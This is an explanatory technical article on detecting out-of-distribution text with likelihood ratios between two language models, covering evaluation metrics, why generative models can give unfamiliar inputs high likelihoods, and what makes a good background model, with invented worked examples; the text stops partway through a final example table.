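# Likelihood-ratio detection of out-of-distribution text, and the cost of the extra language models it needs

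## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how does a language model score an input?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising, while a classifier is in use, inputs that differ in kind from its training data. An ordinary classifier cannot decline such an input and can label it wrongly with high confidence. One remedy is likelihood-ratio detection, which for text compares the probabilities that two language models give to the input. It flags the input unless the model trained on the same kind of data as the classifier gives it a clearly higher probability than the other model does.

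A voice assistant usually begins by sorting each request into an intent, a label for what the user wants done. Schuster, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Multilingual Task Oriented Dialog*, released a dataset for this step that includes 43,000 English requests about alarms, reminders and the weather. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, had annotators write requests that the dataset does not cover, such as "fix a pot of coffee". Given that request, a classifier trained on the dataset divides a total probability of 1 among about a dozen intents, none of which has to do with coffee. The assistant then acts on the most probable intent, so it might set an alarm.

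A classifier may assign a high probability to its chosen label even when the input is out-of-distribution. Its last step, the softmax, exponentiates each label's raw score and divides each result by their sum, so a modest lead in raw score becomes a large share of the probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, which gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

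Gangal and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on adding an "other" intent and training on examples of it. First, users' off-topic requests are open-ended, with slang, rhetorical questions and mixed languages, so no collection of examples will cover them. Second, as the assistant gains users and intents, its ordinary training data grows, and people would have to keep writing off-topic examples in proportion. This is why researchers are interested in methods that need only in-distribution data for training.

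### What counts as out of distribution

An in-distribution input comes from the same source and the same classes as the training data. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the likelihood-ratio method for deep generative models, counts an input as out-of-distribution (OOD) when its true class is absent from the training set. The coffee request is OOD by this definition. Other researchers also count inputs that belong to a training class but come from a different source. This wider usage is common enough that the two cases need separate names.

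Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text into semantic and background features. Semantic features, such as the word "best" in film reviews labelled positive or negative, vary with the label. Background features, such as genre or style, have the same distribution whatever the label. A semantic shift changes the semantic features, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. A background shift changes the background features, as when a classifier of film reviews receives book reviews, where the words of praise stay much the same but "book" replaces "movie". Real inputs often shift in both ways, and Arora and colleagues sort their examples by the dominant shift.

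In *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for image classifiers, Yang, Wang and colleagues define near-OOD data as differing from the training data only in meaning, and far-OOD data as also differing plainly in domain or style. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues apply these definitions to text in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2025). They treat some classes in a dataset as unseen to test near OOD, and use two different datasets to test far OOD.

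Papers use "near OOD" more loosely than this suggests. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023) starts from news categories and counts tweets on similar topics as near, although their sentence construction is quite different. *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models* (2023) uses "near" for articles from another news dataset and "same-domain shift" for unseen categories of the same dataset. It treats same-domain shift as the harder test. A near-OOD result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which datasets it comes from.

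OOD datasets can also contain in-distribution examples. Yang and colleagues removed 1,207 images from one of their OOD sets because the images showed classes from the training data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, found that studies had used receipts as OOD documents even though the training category "budget" contains receipts. The benchmark counts an error when a detector correctly accepts such a receipt as in-distribution.

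### How a language model gives a sentence a probability

An autoregressive language model works from left to right. At each position it gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, given the tokens so far. The chain rule of probability turns these predictions into a probability for the whole sequence. For a text x made of tokens x₁ to x_T:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

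This is the likelihood of the text under the model. The chain rule is exact, so any error comes from the model's individual predictions.

In practice everyone works with log probabilities, which turn the product of token probabilities into a sum of their logarithms. One reason is that the product can be too small for a computer's ordinary number format. A document of 400 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is too small to store, but its natural logarithm is about −921.

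Take a small language model trained on the assistant's requests, and two requests of three tokens each. The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

| Request | First token | Second token | Third token | Likelihood | Log-likelihood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| set an alarm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.08 | −2.53 | 2.3 |
| make some coffee | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.00002 | −10.82 | 36.8 |

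For "set an alarm", the logarithms of the three probabilities are −1.609, −0.693 and −0.223, which add up to −2.53. "Make some coffee" scores more than eight units lower because each of its words is unlikely in text about alarms and weather.

Perplexity is the per-token version. One divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, changes the sign and exponentiates:

perplexity = exp(−(log-likelihood) / T)

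A perplexity of 2.3 means that the probability the model assigned to each actual token was, on average (geometric mean), the same as if there had been 2.3 equally likely tokens. Higher perplexity means lower likelihood per token.

The division by length matters when inputs vary in length. Imagine a six-token request whose tokens are exactly as predictable as those of "set an alarm", with each of the three probabilities occurring twice. Its log-likelihood is −5.05, double the shorter request's, while its perplexity is still 2.3. A detector that used the total would lean towards flagging long requests simply for being long. Arora and colleagues found the whole-sentence probability highly sensitive to length and used a per-token score for that reason. (They call it perplexity, but their formula has no minus sign, so what they define is 1 divided by perplexity, and a low value still points to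 OOD.)

As Zhang and colleagues point out, training a language model already minimises the negative log-likelihood, so standard software computes it. Running the model once over the finished text, called a forward pass, gives the probabilities at all positions.

### From a score to a detector

A detector compares an input's score, such as −10.82, with a threshold. It accepts the input if the score is at or above the threshold and flags it as OOD otherwise. With a threshold of −6, the detector would accept the alarm request and flag the coffee request, and the assistant could then ask the user to rephrase or say that it cannot help.

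Researchers measure a detector by how well its scores separate an in-distribution test set from an OOD one. Suppose five in-distribution requests have log-likelihoods of −2, −3, −4, −6 and −9, and five OOD requests have −5, −7, −8, −11 and −12.

The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it is the chance that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting as half. There are 25 such pairs here. The in-distribution requests at −2, −3 and −4 each score higher than all five OOD requests, the one at −6 scores higher than four, and the one at −9 scores higher than two. That makes 21 of 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5, and anything below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank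 OOD inputs above in-distribution ones.

FPR95 and FPR80 are false positive rates, each measured at a single threshold. FPR95 uses the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, and FPR80 uses the one where it is 80%. Lower is better for both. In this example, "positive" means in-distribution. Accepting 80% of the in-distribution requests, four out of five, requires a threshold of −6. One of the five OOD requests, at −5, is also accepted, so FPR80 is 20%. Accepting at least 95% of the five in-distribution requests means accepting all of them, which lowers the threshold to −9. Three OOD requests are then accepted, so FPR95 is 60%.

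Now let "positive" mean OOD. Catching all five OOD requests requires flagging everything at −5 or below, and that catches two ordinary requests too, at −6 and −9. FPR95 is now 40%. The scores have not changed, and neither has the AUROC, which Hendrycks and Gimpel show to be the same under either convention. (FPR80 happens to be 20% both ways in this example. In general it differs.)

Papers differ on whether in-distribution or OOD inputs are the positive class, and some never state their choice, as Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. They warn that two figures both labelled FPR95 can be different metrics. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat in-distribution inputs as positive, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network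 Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does so. Gangal and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) avoids one clash by renaming an earlier paper's FPR95 to FNR95, the false negative rate.

Gangal and colleagues describe the false positive rate as the share of flagged inputs that are really in-distribution, which would be 2 out of 7, or 29%, in the example above. The usual formula divides by all in-distribution inputs instead, which gives 2 out of 5. They probably used the usual formula, because one of their results is 100%, which is impossible under their description when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs.

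These figures may not reflect how well a detector works in practice, because a benchmark often sets a new threshold for each OOD dataset, whereas a deployed system needs one chosen before it sees the inputs that will cause trouble. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, the detector of Liang and colleagues, on a classifier of small photographs, using a single threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of in-distribution images. At that threshold, ODIN missed 4% of the OOD images from one dataset and 51% of those from another, a set of house numbers, even though its AUROC on the house numbers was 0.90.

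### Two sources of scores

The score can come from the classifier itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest version, the maximum softmax probability, which treats a low probability for the top label as a sign of OOD. It needs no extra computation because the classifier already produces this probability. It also works better than the noise experiment might suggest. On a mixture of OOD images, the digit classifier's average top probability was 89%, but the AUROC was still 0.91 because the probabilities for real digits were usually higher. The top probability can therefore rank inputs fairly well even though it is a poor measure of confidence. Results on text were less consistent. With five newsgroup topics held out of training, the AUROC was 0.75.

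The other source is a generative model, which estimates p(x), the probability of the input x itself, whereas a classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of label y given x. A generative model needs only examples of in-distribution text, without labels. Zhang and colleagues call this setting unsupervised OOD detection, where "unsupervised" means without class labels.

Arora and colleagues show why a classifier's confidence and the likelihood p(x) should catch different inputs. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) × p(y). If background and semantic features are independent, and the background does not depend on the label, then p(x | y) is the probability of the background times the probability of the semantic features given y. The background factor is the same for every label, so it cancels when the classifier's probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. A perfect classifier's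 confidence therefore does not change when only the background shifts. The likelihood p(x) keeps both factors, so it changes when either the background or the semantic features shift.

Their experiments mostly support this. With film reviews as in-distribution data and Yelp reviews of businesses as OOD, a language model's per-token likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.575 for maximum softmax probability. With unseen categories of news as OOD, likelihood did worse, at 0.602 against 0.789. The first result may not be a practical success, though, because the film-review classifier labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, slightly better than it did on film reviews. A filter that rejected the Yelp reviews would have scored very well on the benchmark while discarding correct answers.

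The likelihood ratio is a generative score. Both of its models score the text of the request, and the calculation doesn't use the classifier's prediction. The request "fix a pot of coffee" gets the same ratio whichever intent the classifier predicts, and at any level of confidence. The ratio uses a second model because a single model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones.

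## Why can an unfamiliar input get a high likelihood?

In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed training a generative model on a classifier's data and rejecting any input to which the model gives a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail badly on images. They trained Glow, a generative model that computes an exact likelihood for each image, on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. When they scored photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, these got higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 photographs, even the ones Glow had trained on. The same happened when they trained Glow on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing, and scored the handwritten digits of MNIST.

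The table gives average scores in bits per dimension. This score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower score means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Its own test images | OOD images | The same OOD images, under a Glow trained on their own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) | 2.057 |
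| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) | 1.262 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits for the whole image, or a factor of about 2³³⁰⁰ in likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same reversal with PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel much as a language model predicts tokens, and with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which models an image through a short internal code. The reversal occurs in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 photographs the higher likelihood. Images of a single colour got the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits under the CIFAR-10 model. Yet none of the images that model generates look like house numbers.

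### What raises the likelihood in images, DNA and text

Ren and colleagues repeated the clothing experiment with a later version of PixelCNN and got an AUROC of 0.091, so a random digit received a higher likelihood than a random piece of clothing about 91% of the time. Both datasets have black backgrounds, stored as pixels of value zero. The log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of zero pixels in the image, so this share accounts for about 72% of the variance in log-likelihood. The most likely clothing images were mostly sandals and the most likely digits were 1s, both of which leave much of the frame black. In a pixel-by-pixel map, the background dominated the total log-likelihood.

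"Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection" describes a test on DNA using an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. The LSTM was trained on genome fragments from known bacteria, then used to score fragments from bacteria discovered later. The AUROC was 0.626, where 0.5 is chance, so the likelihood separated the two groups weakly but in the right direction. Much of the variation in the score came from GC-content, the percentage of a sequence's bases that are G or C. GC-content ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, and an unfamiliar bacterium can outscore a familiar one because of its mix of bases, without sharing any of the patterns that identify the familiar one.

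The most extreme result is for text. Zhang and colleagues took 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to internet discussion groups, as in-distribution data and SST-2, single sentences from film reviews, as OOD. The likelihood from Llama-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.008. A film sentence outscored a post in more than 99% of pairs. A 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 did no better (0.009), and neither did Mistral 7B, a model from another developer (0.008). (Their symbol for this score is the one they use for the model before fine-tuning, so it's not certain that the likelihood came from the fine-tuned model.)

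Zhang and colleagues attribute this to length, since the posts are much longer than the film sentences, and their other results support this explanation. The AUROC rose to 0.755 when the OOD set was IMDB, which consists of whole film reviews, often several paragraphs long. It fell to 0.002 with one-sentence image captions. When the in-distribution and OOD texts were both short requests to a voice assistant, from the dataset for which Gangal and colleagues had annotators write off-topic requests, plain likelihood reached 0.960. Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would therefore greatly improve the results on film sentences and image captions but make those on whole reviews and assistant requests much worse.

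### What dividing by length can repair

Every token multiplies the likelihood by a number no greater than 1, so a longer text can only lose. Take a 300-token newsgroup post whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.2, and a 20-token film sentence whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.02. (These numbers are invented.)

| Text | Tokens | Log-probability per token | Total log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
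| Newsgroup post | 300 | −1.61 | −482.8 |
| Film sentence | 20 | −3.91 | −78.2 |

The film sentence's total log-likelihood is more than 400 units higher than the post's, although each of its tokens is ten times less predictable. For its total to be as low as the post's, its tokens would need a typical probability of about 3 in 100 billion. A detector that flags low totals could not flag the film sentence without also flagging the post.

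Dividing by length puts the two texts in the right order, at −1.61 and −3.91. It would probably correct much of the SST-2 result, but Zhang and colleagues did not include a per-token score in their comparison on these datasets, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Length still affects a per-token score, but less. The first few tokens have little context before them, so they tend to be hard to predict, and they make up more of a short text than of a long one.

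Dividing a likelihood score by the input's length can't correct for any confounder other than length. The DNA fragments all have 250 bases and the clothing and digit images all have 784 pixels, so dividing by size doesn't change the rankings. Bits per dimension is already a per-pixel score, and it still rates the unfamiliar images as more likely.

The same can happen in text. Suppose two requests have ten tokens each. The in-distribution one has five common function words, with probability 0.5 each, and five content words, with probability 0.05 each. The OOD one has eight function words, also at 0.5, and two content words at 0.01. The in-distribution request has an average log-probability of −1.84 per token, and the OOD request −1.48. The OOD request scores higher because it has more function words, even though its content words are one-fifth as likely. This may partly explain why Arora and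 colleagues' per-token score did so much worse on unseen categories of news than on reviews of businesses.

### Common backgrounds and simple inputs

Ren and colleagues explain their two cases by splitting an input into a background part and a semantic part. If the model generates the two independently, the log-likelihood is a sum:

log p(x) = log p + log p(semantic)

Only the semantic part distinguishes a shirt from a digit, but most pixels in these images are background, so the background term dominates the likelihood. The paper suggests that frequent words such as "the" play the same role in text. This explanation fits the findings on zero pixels and GC-content well, but it fits the newsgroup result only if the number of tokens also counts as background. A weakness of the explanation is that it doesn't specify in advance what the background is, so a researcher may recognise the confounder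 only after the detector has failed.

A more general version is that generative models give high likelihoods to simple inputs. There is experimental evidence for this, not just a correlation. Nalisnick and colleagues pulled the pixel values of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images towards mid-grey, which lowers the contrast and leaves the objects in place, and the likelihood of both sets rose. They also derived the effect for a simplified Glow. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them. Under a second-order approximation, the average log-likelihood of house numbers minus that of photographs is

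(1 / 2σ²) × (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

Here 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the differences in variance for the three colour channels, σ² is a fixed variance inside the model, and the α's depend on what the model has learned. Since the α's appear only as squares, the expression can't be negative, whatever values training gives them. The approximation is crude, as the paper acknowledges, but it agrees with the experiments.

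If simplicity were the whole problem, subtracting a measure of it should solve it. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) includes a test of such a correction, on a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST.<br>

*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* reports that plain likelihood gets an AUROC of 0.165 for digits and 1.000 for random noise. The correction raises the AUROC for digits to 0.932 but lowers it for noise to 0.490, which is no better than guessing. Noise is as complex as an image can be, so the correction cancels the low likelihood that made it detectable.

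### The most probable input is rarely the one that occurs

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times more probable than any particular sequence with ten tails. But there are about 17 trillion sequences with ten tails and only one with none, so exactly ten tails come up about 13% of the time, while 100 heads come up about 0.003% of the time.

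Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that house numbers are to the CIFAR-10 model what 100 heads is to the coin. Almost everything a model generates comes from its typical set, the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to the model's average, or entropy. An input can fall outside this set by being too probable. Their test takes a batch of M inputs and flags it when

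| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H | > ε

where H is the entropy, estimated from the training data, and ε is a threshold set on held-out data.

With the CIFAR-10 Glow, the test flagged every batch of ten house numbers but only 42% of batches of two. With the clothing Glow, it flagged every batch of ten digits and 14% of batches of two. An assistant has to decide about one request at a time, so the results for small batches matter more here. The test also works only if unfamiliar inputs get higher or lower likelihoods than familiar ones. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave pictures of letters almost the same likelihoods as clothing. The test flagged 1% of batches of 25 letters, fewer than the 5% of clothing batches it flagged by mistake.

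The DNA likelihoods also overlap heavily, so a typicality test is unlikely to help much there. For the newsgroup posts, a two-sided test on the total likelihood would flag the film sentences as too probable, but it would also flag short posts for the same reason.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain how a model can give an image a high likelihood and never generate anything like it. For continuous data, the likelihood is a density (probability per unit of volume), so a region with a small enough volume can have a very high density and almost no probability. In their example, a model in three dimensions has two clusters. The in-distribution cluster has width σ in two directions, and the OOD cluster has width σ in only one. Both have a tiny width ε in the remaining directions. If the OOD cluster has a share δ of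 the probability, its peak density is higher than the in-distribution cluster's whenever ε is less than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the OOD peak is ten times as dense, even though only one sample in a thousand comes from the OOD cluster.

This also explains why the reversal happens only one way. Simple images vary in fewer directions, so they can occupy a tiny volume and have little total probability even at high density. If complex images had a high density under a model of simple ones, their larger volume would give them a lot of probability, and the model would generate them. This argument does not apply directly to text, where the coin example is a better guide, because a language model gives each sequence a probability rather than a density.

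### Errors in the learned model

The explanations so far apply even if the model is right, but it may also be wrong. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) points out that many different models fit the same training data, and that ordinary training picks one of them. That model's likelihoods may be unreliable on inputs far from the training data, just as a classifier's predictions are.

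If these errors differ from one training run to the next, averaging several models should reduce them. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues averaged five Glow models with different starting parameters and got nearly identical results. Ren and colleagues also tried five models, subtracting a penalty where the models disagreed. The AUROC for clothing against digits was 0.221, still far worse than guessing. For DNA it was 0.628, compared with 0.626 for a single model.

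Averaging would not remove errors that all the models share. Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier findings that flow models such as Glow respond mainly to correlations between neighbouring pixels, which many kinds of image have in common. They use this to explain why the misplaced density falls on real datasets like SVHN. This explanation is plausible for Glow, but it doesn't cover the LSTM or Llama-2, which don't process images.

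### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from an identity. When a model p scores inputs from a source Q, the average log-likelihood is

E[log p(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ p) − H(Q)

H(Q) is the entropy of the source, which measures how unpredictable its inputs are even to a perfect model of it. KL(Q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra penalty for mismatch between the model and the source. This penalty should be large for OOD inputs, but if their entropy is low enough, they still get a higher likelihood on average than in-distribution inputs.

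In the Glow results, house numbers take 2.389 bits per value under the CIFAR-10 model and 2.057 under a model of house numbers. The entropy is the same in both cases, so the difference of 0.332 bits is extra mismatch. The extra mismatch would have had to be 1.407 bits for house numbers to score as badly as CIFAR-10 photographs, which take 3.464 bits per value. For digits under the clothing model, it was 0.571 bits and would have had to be 1.696. Both models fit the unfamiliar images worse than a model of those images does, but the difference is too small to offset how predictable the images are.

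The identity also covers the other two cases. The length effect arises because a text's entropy is a sum over its tokens, so longer posts tend to get lower likelihoods. In DNA, a sequence with equal shares of the four letters can have an entropy of up to 2 bits per base. At a GC-content of 75%, the maximum is 1.81 bits per base, a difference of 47 bits over 250 bases. By this reasoning, a sequence with very low GC-content should also get a high likelihood, but Ren and colleagues mention only high GC-content.

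Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that when OOD inputs score higher on average than in-distribution inputs, a random OOD input will often, though not necessarily, score higher than a random in-distribution one. If the average gap is five times the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the OOD input scores higher at least 96% of the time.

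Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem themselves discuss a serious objection to the entropy explanation. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in 2021 that poor model fit is the most likely cause. If no CIFAR-10 photograph could be a picture of a house number, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers a likelihood of zero, and no difference in entropy could outweigh that. Real models give them a likelihood above zero, so some of the failure must be model error. The objection is weaker for text, because someone could post a single sentence about a film to a newsgroup. Even a perfect model of newsgroup posts would therefore give that sentence some probability, perhaps more than it gives to any particular long post.

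It is still unclear how much of the failure comes from entropy and how much from model error. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem left the measurement to later work because entropy is hard to estimate for high-dimensional data, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) still pursues the entropy explanation for flow models. Detection may not require the answer, though. Scoring the same house-number image under both Glow models and subtracting one score from the other cancels the entropy on average and leaves the 0.332 bits per value, or about 1,000 bits per image.

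## How does the likelihood ratio correct for this?

Subtracting the two Glow scores leaves a useful signal only because Nalisnick and colleagues trained the second model on house numbers. A detector cannot count on that, since nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. Ren and colleagues use a background model instead, a second generative model meant to capture what familiar and unfamiliar inputs have in common. The model trained on in-distribution data is the foreground model. With p_f for the foreground model's probability and p_b for the background model's, the score is the log-likelihood ratio (LLR):

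LLR(x) = log p_f(x) − log p_b(x)

A low value points to OOD.

### What cancels

Ren and colleagues suppose every position in the input has a hidden label, B for background or S for semantic. The background positions together form x_B, and the semantic positions form x_S. If the two parts are independent, log p(x) is the sum of log p(x_B) and log p(x_S).

With the labels in hand, one could score p(x_S) and ignore the rest. Nobody has the labels, so the method applies the same split to both models and subtracts:

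LLR(x) = [log p_f(x_B) − log p_b(x_B)] + [log p_f(x_S) − log p_b(x_S)]

Now assume that both models fit the background equally well. The first bracket is then close to zero, which leaves

LLR(x) ≈ log p_f(x_S) − log p_b(x_S)

The derivation also assumes that the foreground model is more sharply peaked on the semantic part than the background model is, so that the second bracket does not vanish too. The labels appear only in the argument, and the score is computed from just the two likelihoods of the whole input.

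For a language model, the ratio is a sum over tokens, where x_<t stands for the tokens before position t:

LLR(x) = Σ log [ p_f(x_t | x_<t) / p_b(x_t | x_<t) ]

This sum is exact, and one can sort its terms into background and semantic ones even if the two parts are not independent. With language models, the method therefore needs only the weaker assumption that the two models give each background token about the same probability, given the tokens before it.

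Here are two requests to the voice assistant, with new invented log-probabilities. "Set an alarm" is in-distribution, and "is it on" is OOD.

| Request | Foreground, per token | Background, per token | Foreground total | Background total | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| set an alarm | −2.0, −1.0, −1.5 | −5.0, −1.2, −7.0 | −4.5 | −13.2 | 8.7 |
| is it on | −1.2, −1.0, −1.8 | −1.3, −1.1, −1.9 | −4.0 | −4.3 | 0.3 |

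Plain likelihood ranks the OOD request higher, at −4.0 against −4.5, because all its words are common. The ratio reverses the order. In the first request, "alarm" adds 5.5 to the ratio and "set" adds 3.0, while "an" adds only 0.2. In the second request, each word adds 0.1, since the background model predicts these words almost as well as the foreground model.

The method can also flag requests that the assistant should handle. Someone who has just set an alarm might well ask "is it on", and that request would still get 0.3. A high ratio requires words that are characteristic of the training data, so the method tends to flag requests with generic wording along with out-of-distribution ones.

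### Where real text breaks the assumptions

Whether a word is filler depends on the sentence. "On" is filler in many sentences, but in "turn the alarm on" it distinguishes the request from "turn the alarm off". If the background model predicted "on" as well as the foreground model does in both cases, the word's probabilities would cancel in the ratio, and it would not affect the score in either.

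In ordinary grammar, articles are not independent of topic words. "An" comes before "alarm" and "a" before "reminder", so the article already carries information about the topic. The per-token sum doesn't need independence, but "an" cancels only if both models fit it equally well, and the dependence undermines that assumption. A foreground model trained on many sentences about alarms gives "an" a higher probability after "set" than a background model does, so "an" no longer cancels.

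The assumption of equal fit also necessarily fails when the background model learns from text with random substitutions, as Ren and colleagues' does. Suppose the substitution rate is μ and a common word has probability p whatever precedes it. In the altered text, its probability is about (1 − μ)p, because substitution removes a share μ of its occurrences. Even a perfect background model therefore gives each such word a log-probability that is lower than the foreground model's by −log(1 − μ). At a rate of 10%, this difference is 0.105, about the same as the differences in "is it on".

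That is negligible over three words, but an OOD message with 100 such words would score about 10.5, more than "set an alarm". The ratio therefore makes long inputs look too familiar, whereas plain likelihood makes them look too unfamiliar. Dividing the ratio by the number of tokens corrects for this. The two requests then score 2.9 and 0.1, and the long message scores about 0.1.

The peakedness assumption is safe for in-distribution text because the foreground model was trained on it. But we can't predict from the derivation how the two models will score OOD topic words. If the foreground model gives "coffee" less probability than the background model does, the word's log ratio is negative, which helps identify the request as OOD. If it gives "coffee" more, the request looks more like in-distribution text.

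### The best test between two known sources

A second justification does not need the split. Suppose every input comes from one of two sources with known densities, p_in and p_out. A detector can err by flagging an in-distribution input or by accepting an OOD one. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that, among all detectors that make the first error equally often, the one that compares p_in(x)/p_out(x) with a threshold makes the second error least often. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, apply this result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to OOD detection and conclude that the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC. Lin and Gu (2023), in *FLatS*, prove this last step. The AUROC is highest because the ratio is optimal at every rate of the first error, so no other detector's ROC curve rises above its curve.

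Zhang and Wischik illustrate the failure of plain likelihood with two bell curves, both centred on zero. In-distribution values have a standard deviation of 1, and OOD values have a much smaller one. Lin and Gu use the same example with an OOD standard deviation of 0.1. The in-distribution density is highest at zero, but the OOD density there is ten times higher. The best test therefore flags values near zero as OOD and accepts those further out. Its AUROC is 0.937, while plain likelihood gets 0.063 even with a perfect model of the in-distribution data. House numbers relate to the CIFAR-10 photographs in much the same way.

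In practice nobody knows p_out. Zhang and Wischik interpret Bishop's 1994 proposal to reject inputs with low likelihood as assuming that p_out is uniform. Dividing by a constant doesn't change any ranking, so plain likelihood is already a likelihood-ratio test, but it uses a poor guess about what OOD inputs look like, especially for text. Under a uniform distribution nearly every input would be a meaningless string of characters, as Zhang and colleagues point out, whereas an off-topic request is a meaningful sentence.

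Zhang and Wischik treat every background model as a stand-in for p_out. They include the complexity correction, which adds an image's compressed length L(x), in bits, to its base-2 log-likelihood. The result is a log-likelihood ratio against a distribution proportional to 2^(−L(x)), which gives higher probability to images that compress well.

This view excludes very few scores, because almost any score can be written as a likelihood ratio if one can choose afterwards which distribution stands in for p_out. Zhang and Wischik can write even the entropy of a classifier's predicted labels this way, using a distribution they admit nobody has examined. The optimality result applies only to the ratio with the true p_out, so writing a score as a likelihood ratio doesn't make it optimal.

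The two requests show how far a stand-in can be from the real thing. Suppose 5% of requests are OOD and take the background model literally as the OOD density. By Bayes' rule,

P(OOD | x) = 1 / (1 + 19 × e^LLR)

where 19 is 0.95/0.05. For "is it on", with a ratio of 0.3, this gives just under 4%, less than the 5% that applied before anyone read the request. To reach even odds, the ratio would have to fall to −2.9. A threshold between 0.3 and 8.7 catches "is it on" only because the ranking is right. The ratio's size is not a usable probability, so the threshold has to come from data.

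### What makes a background model good

The identity from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem gives a more practical criterion. One can apply it to both models, for inputs from any source r. The foreground model's average log-likelihood is −KL(r ‖ p_f) − H(r), and the background model's is −KL(r ‖ p_b) − H(r). Subtracting cancels the entropy H(r):

E[LLR(x)] = KL(r ‖ p_b) − KL(r ‖ p_f)

On average, then, the ratio measures how much better the foreground model fits the source than the background model does. This difference should be large for in-distribution inputs and small or negative for OOD inputs. A good background model therefore fits in-distribution inputs badly and OOD inputs well.

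Let P be the in-distribution source and Q the OOD source. The average score of P's inputs minus that of Q's inputs is

- for plain likelihood: KL(Q ‖ p_f) − KL(P ‖ p_f) + H(Q) − H(P)
- for the ratio: KL(Q ‖ p_f) − KL(P ‖ p_f) + KL(P ‖ p_b) − KL(Q ‖ p_b)

The ratio replaces a difference in entropy, which depends only on the data, with a difference that also depends on the background model. A uniform background model makes no correction. If there are N possible inputs, KL(P ‖ p_b) equals log N − H(P), and likewise for Q, so the last two terms reduce to the original entropy difference, H(Q) − H(P).

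*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* uses a single model and targets the entropy term directly by adding noise to the inputs. In one test, the AUROC rose to nearly 1 once the noise level passed about 0.01. That result supports the entropy explanation, but the noise was added to OOD inputs, which requires already knowing which inputs are OOD.

An invented language of three words illustrates the criterion. In-distribution text is 50% "the", 45% "alarm" and 5% "coffee", and OOD text is 95% "the", 1% "alarm" and 4% "coffee". The foreground model matches the in-distribution word frequencies exactly. The table gives average scores per word.

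| Score | In-distribution | OOD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | −0.86 | −0.79 | −0.07 |
| Ratio, uniform background | 0.24 | 0.31 | −0.07 |
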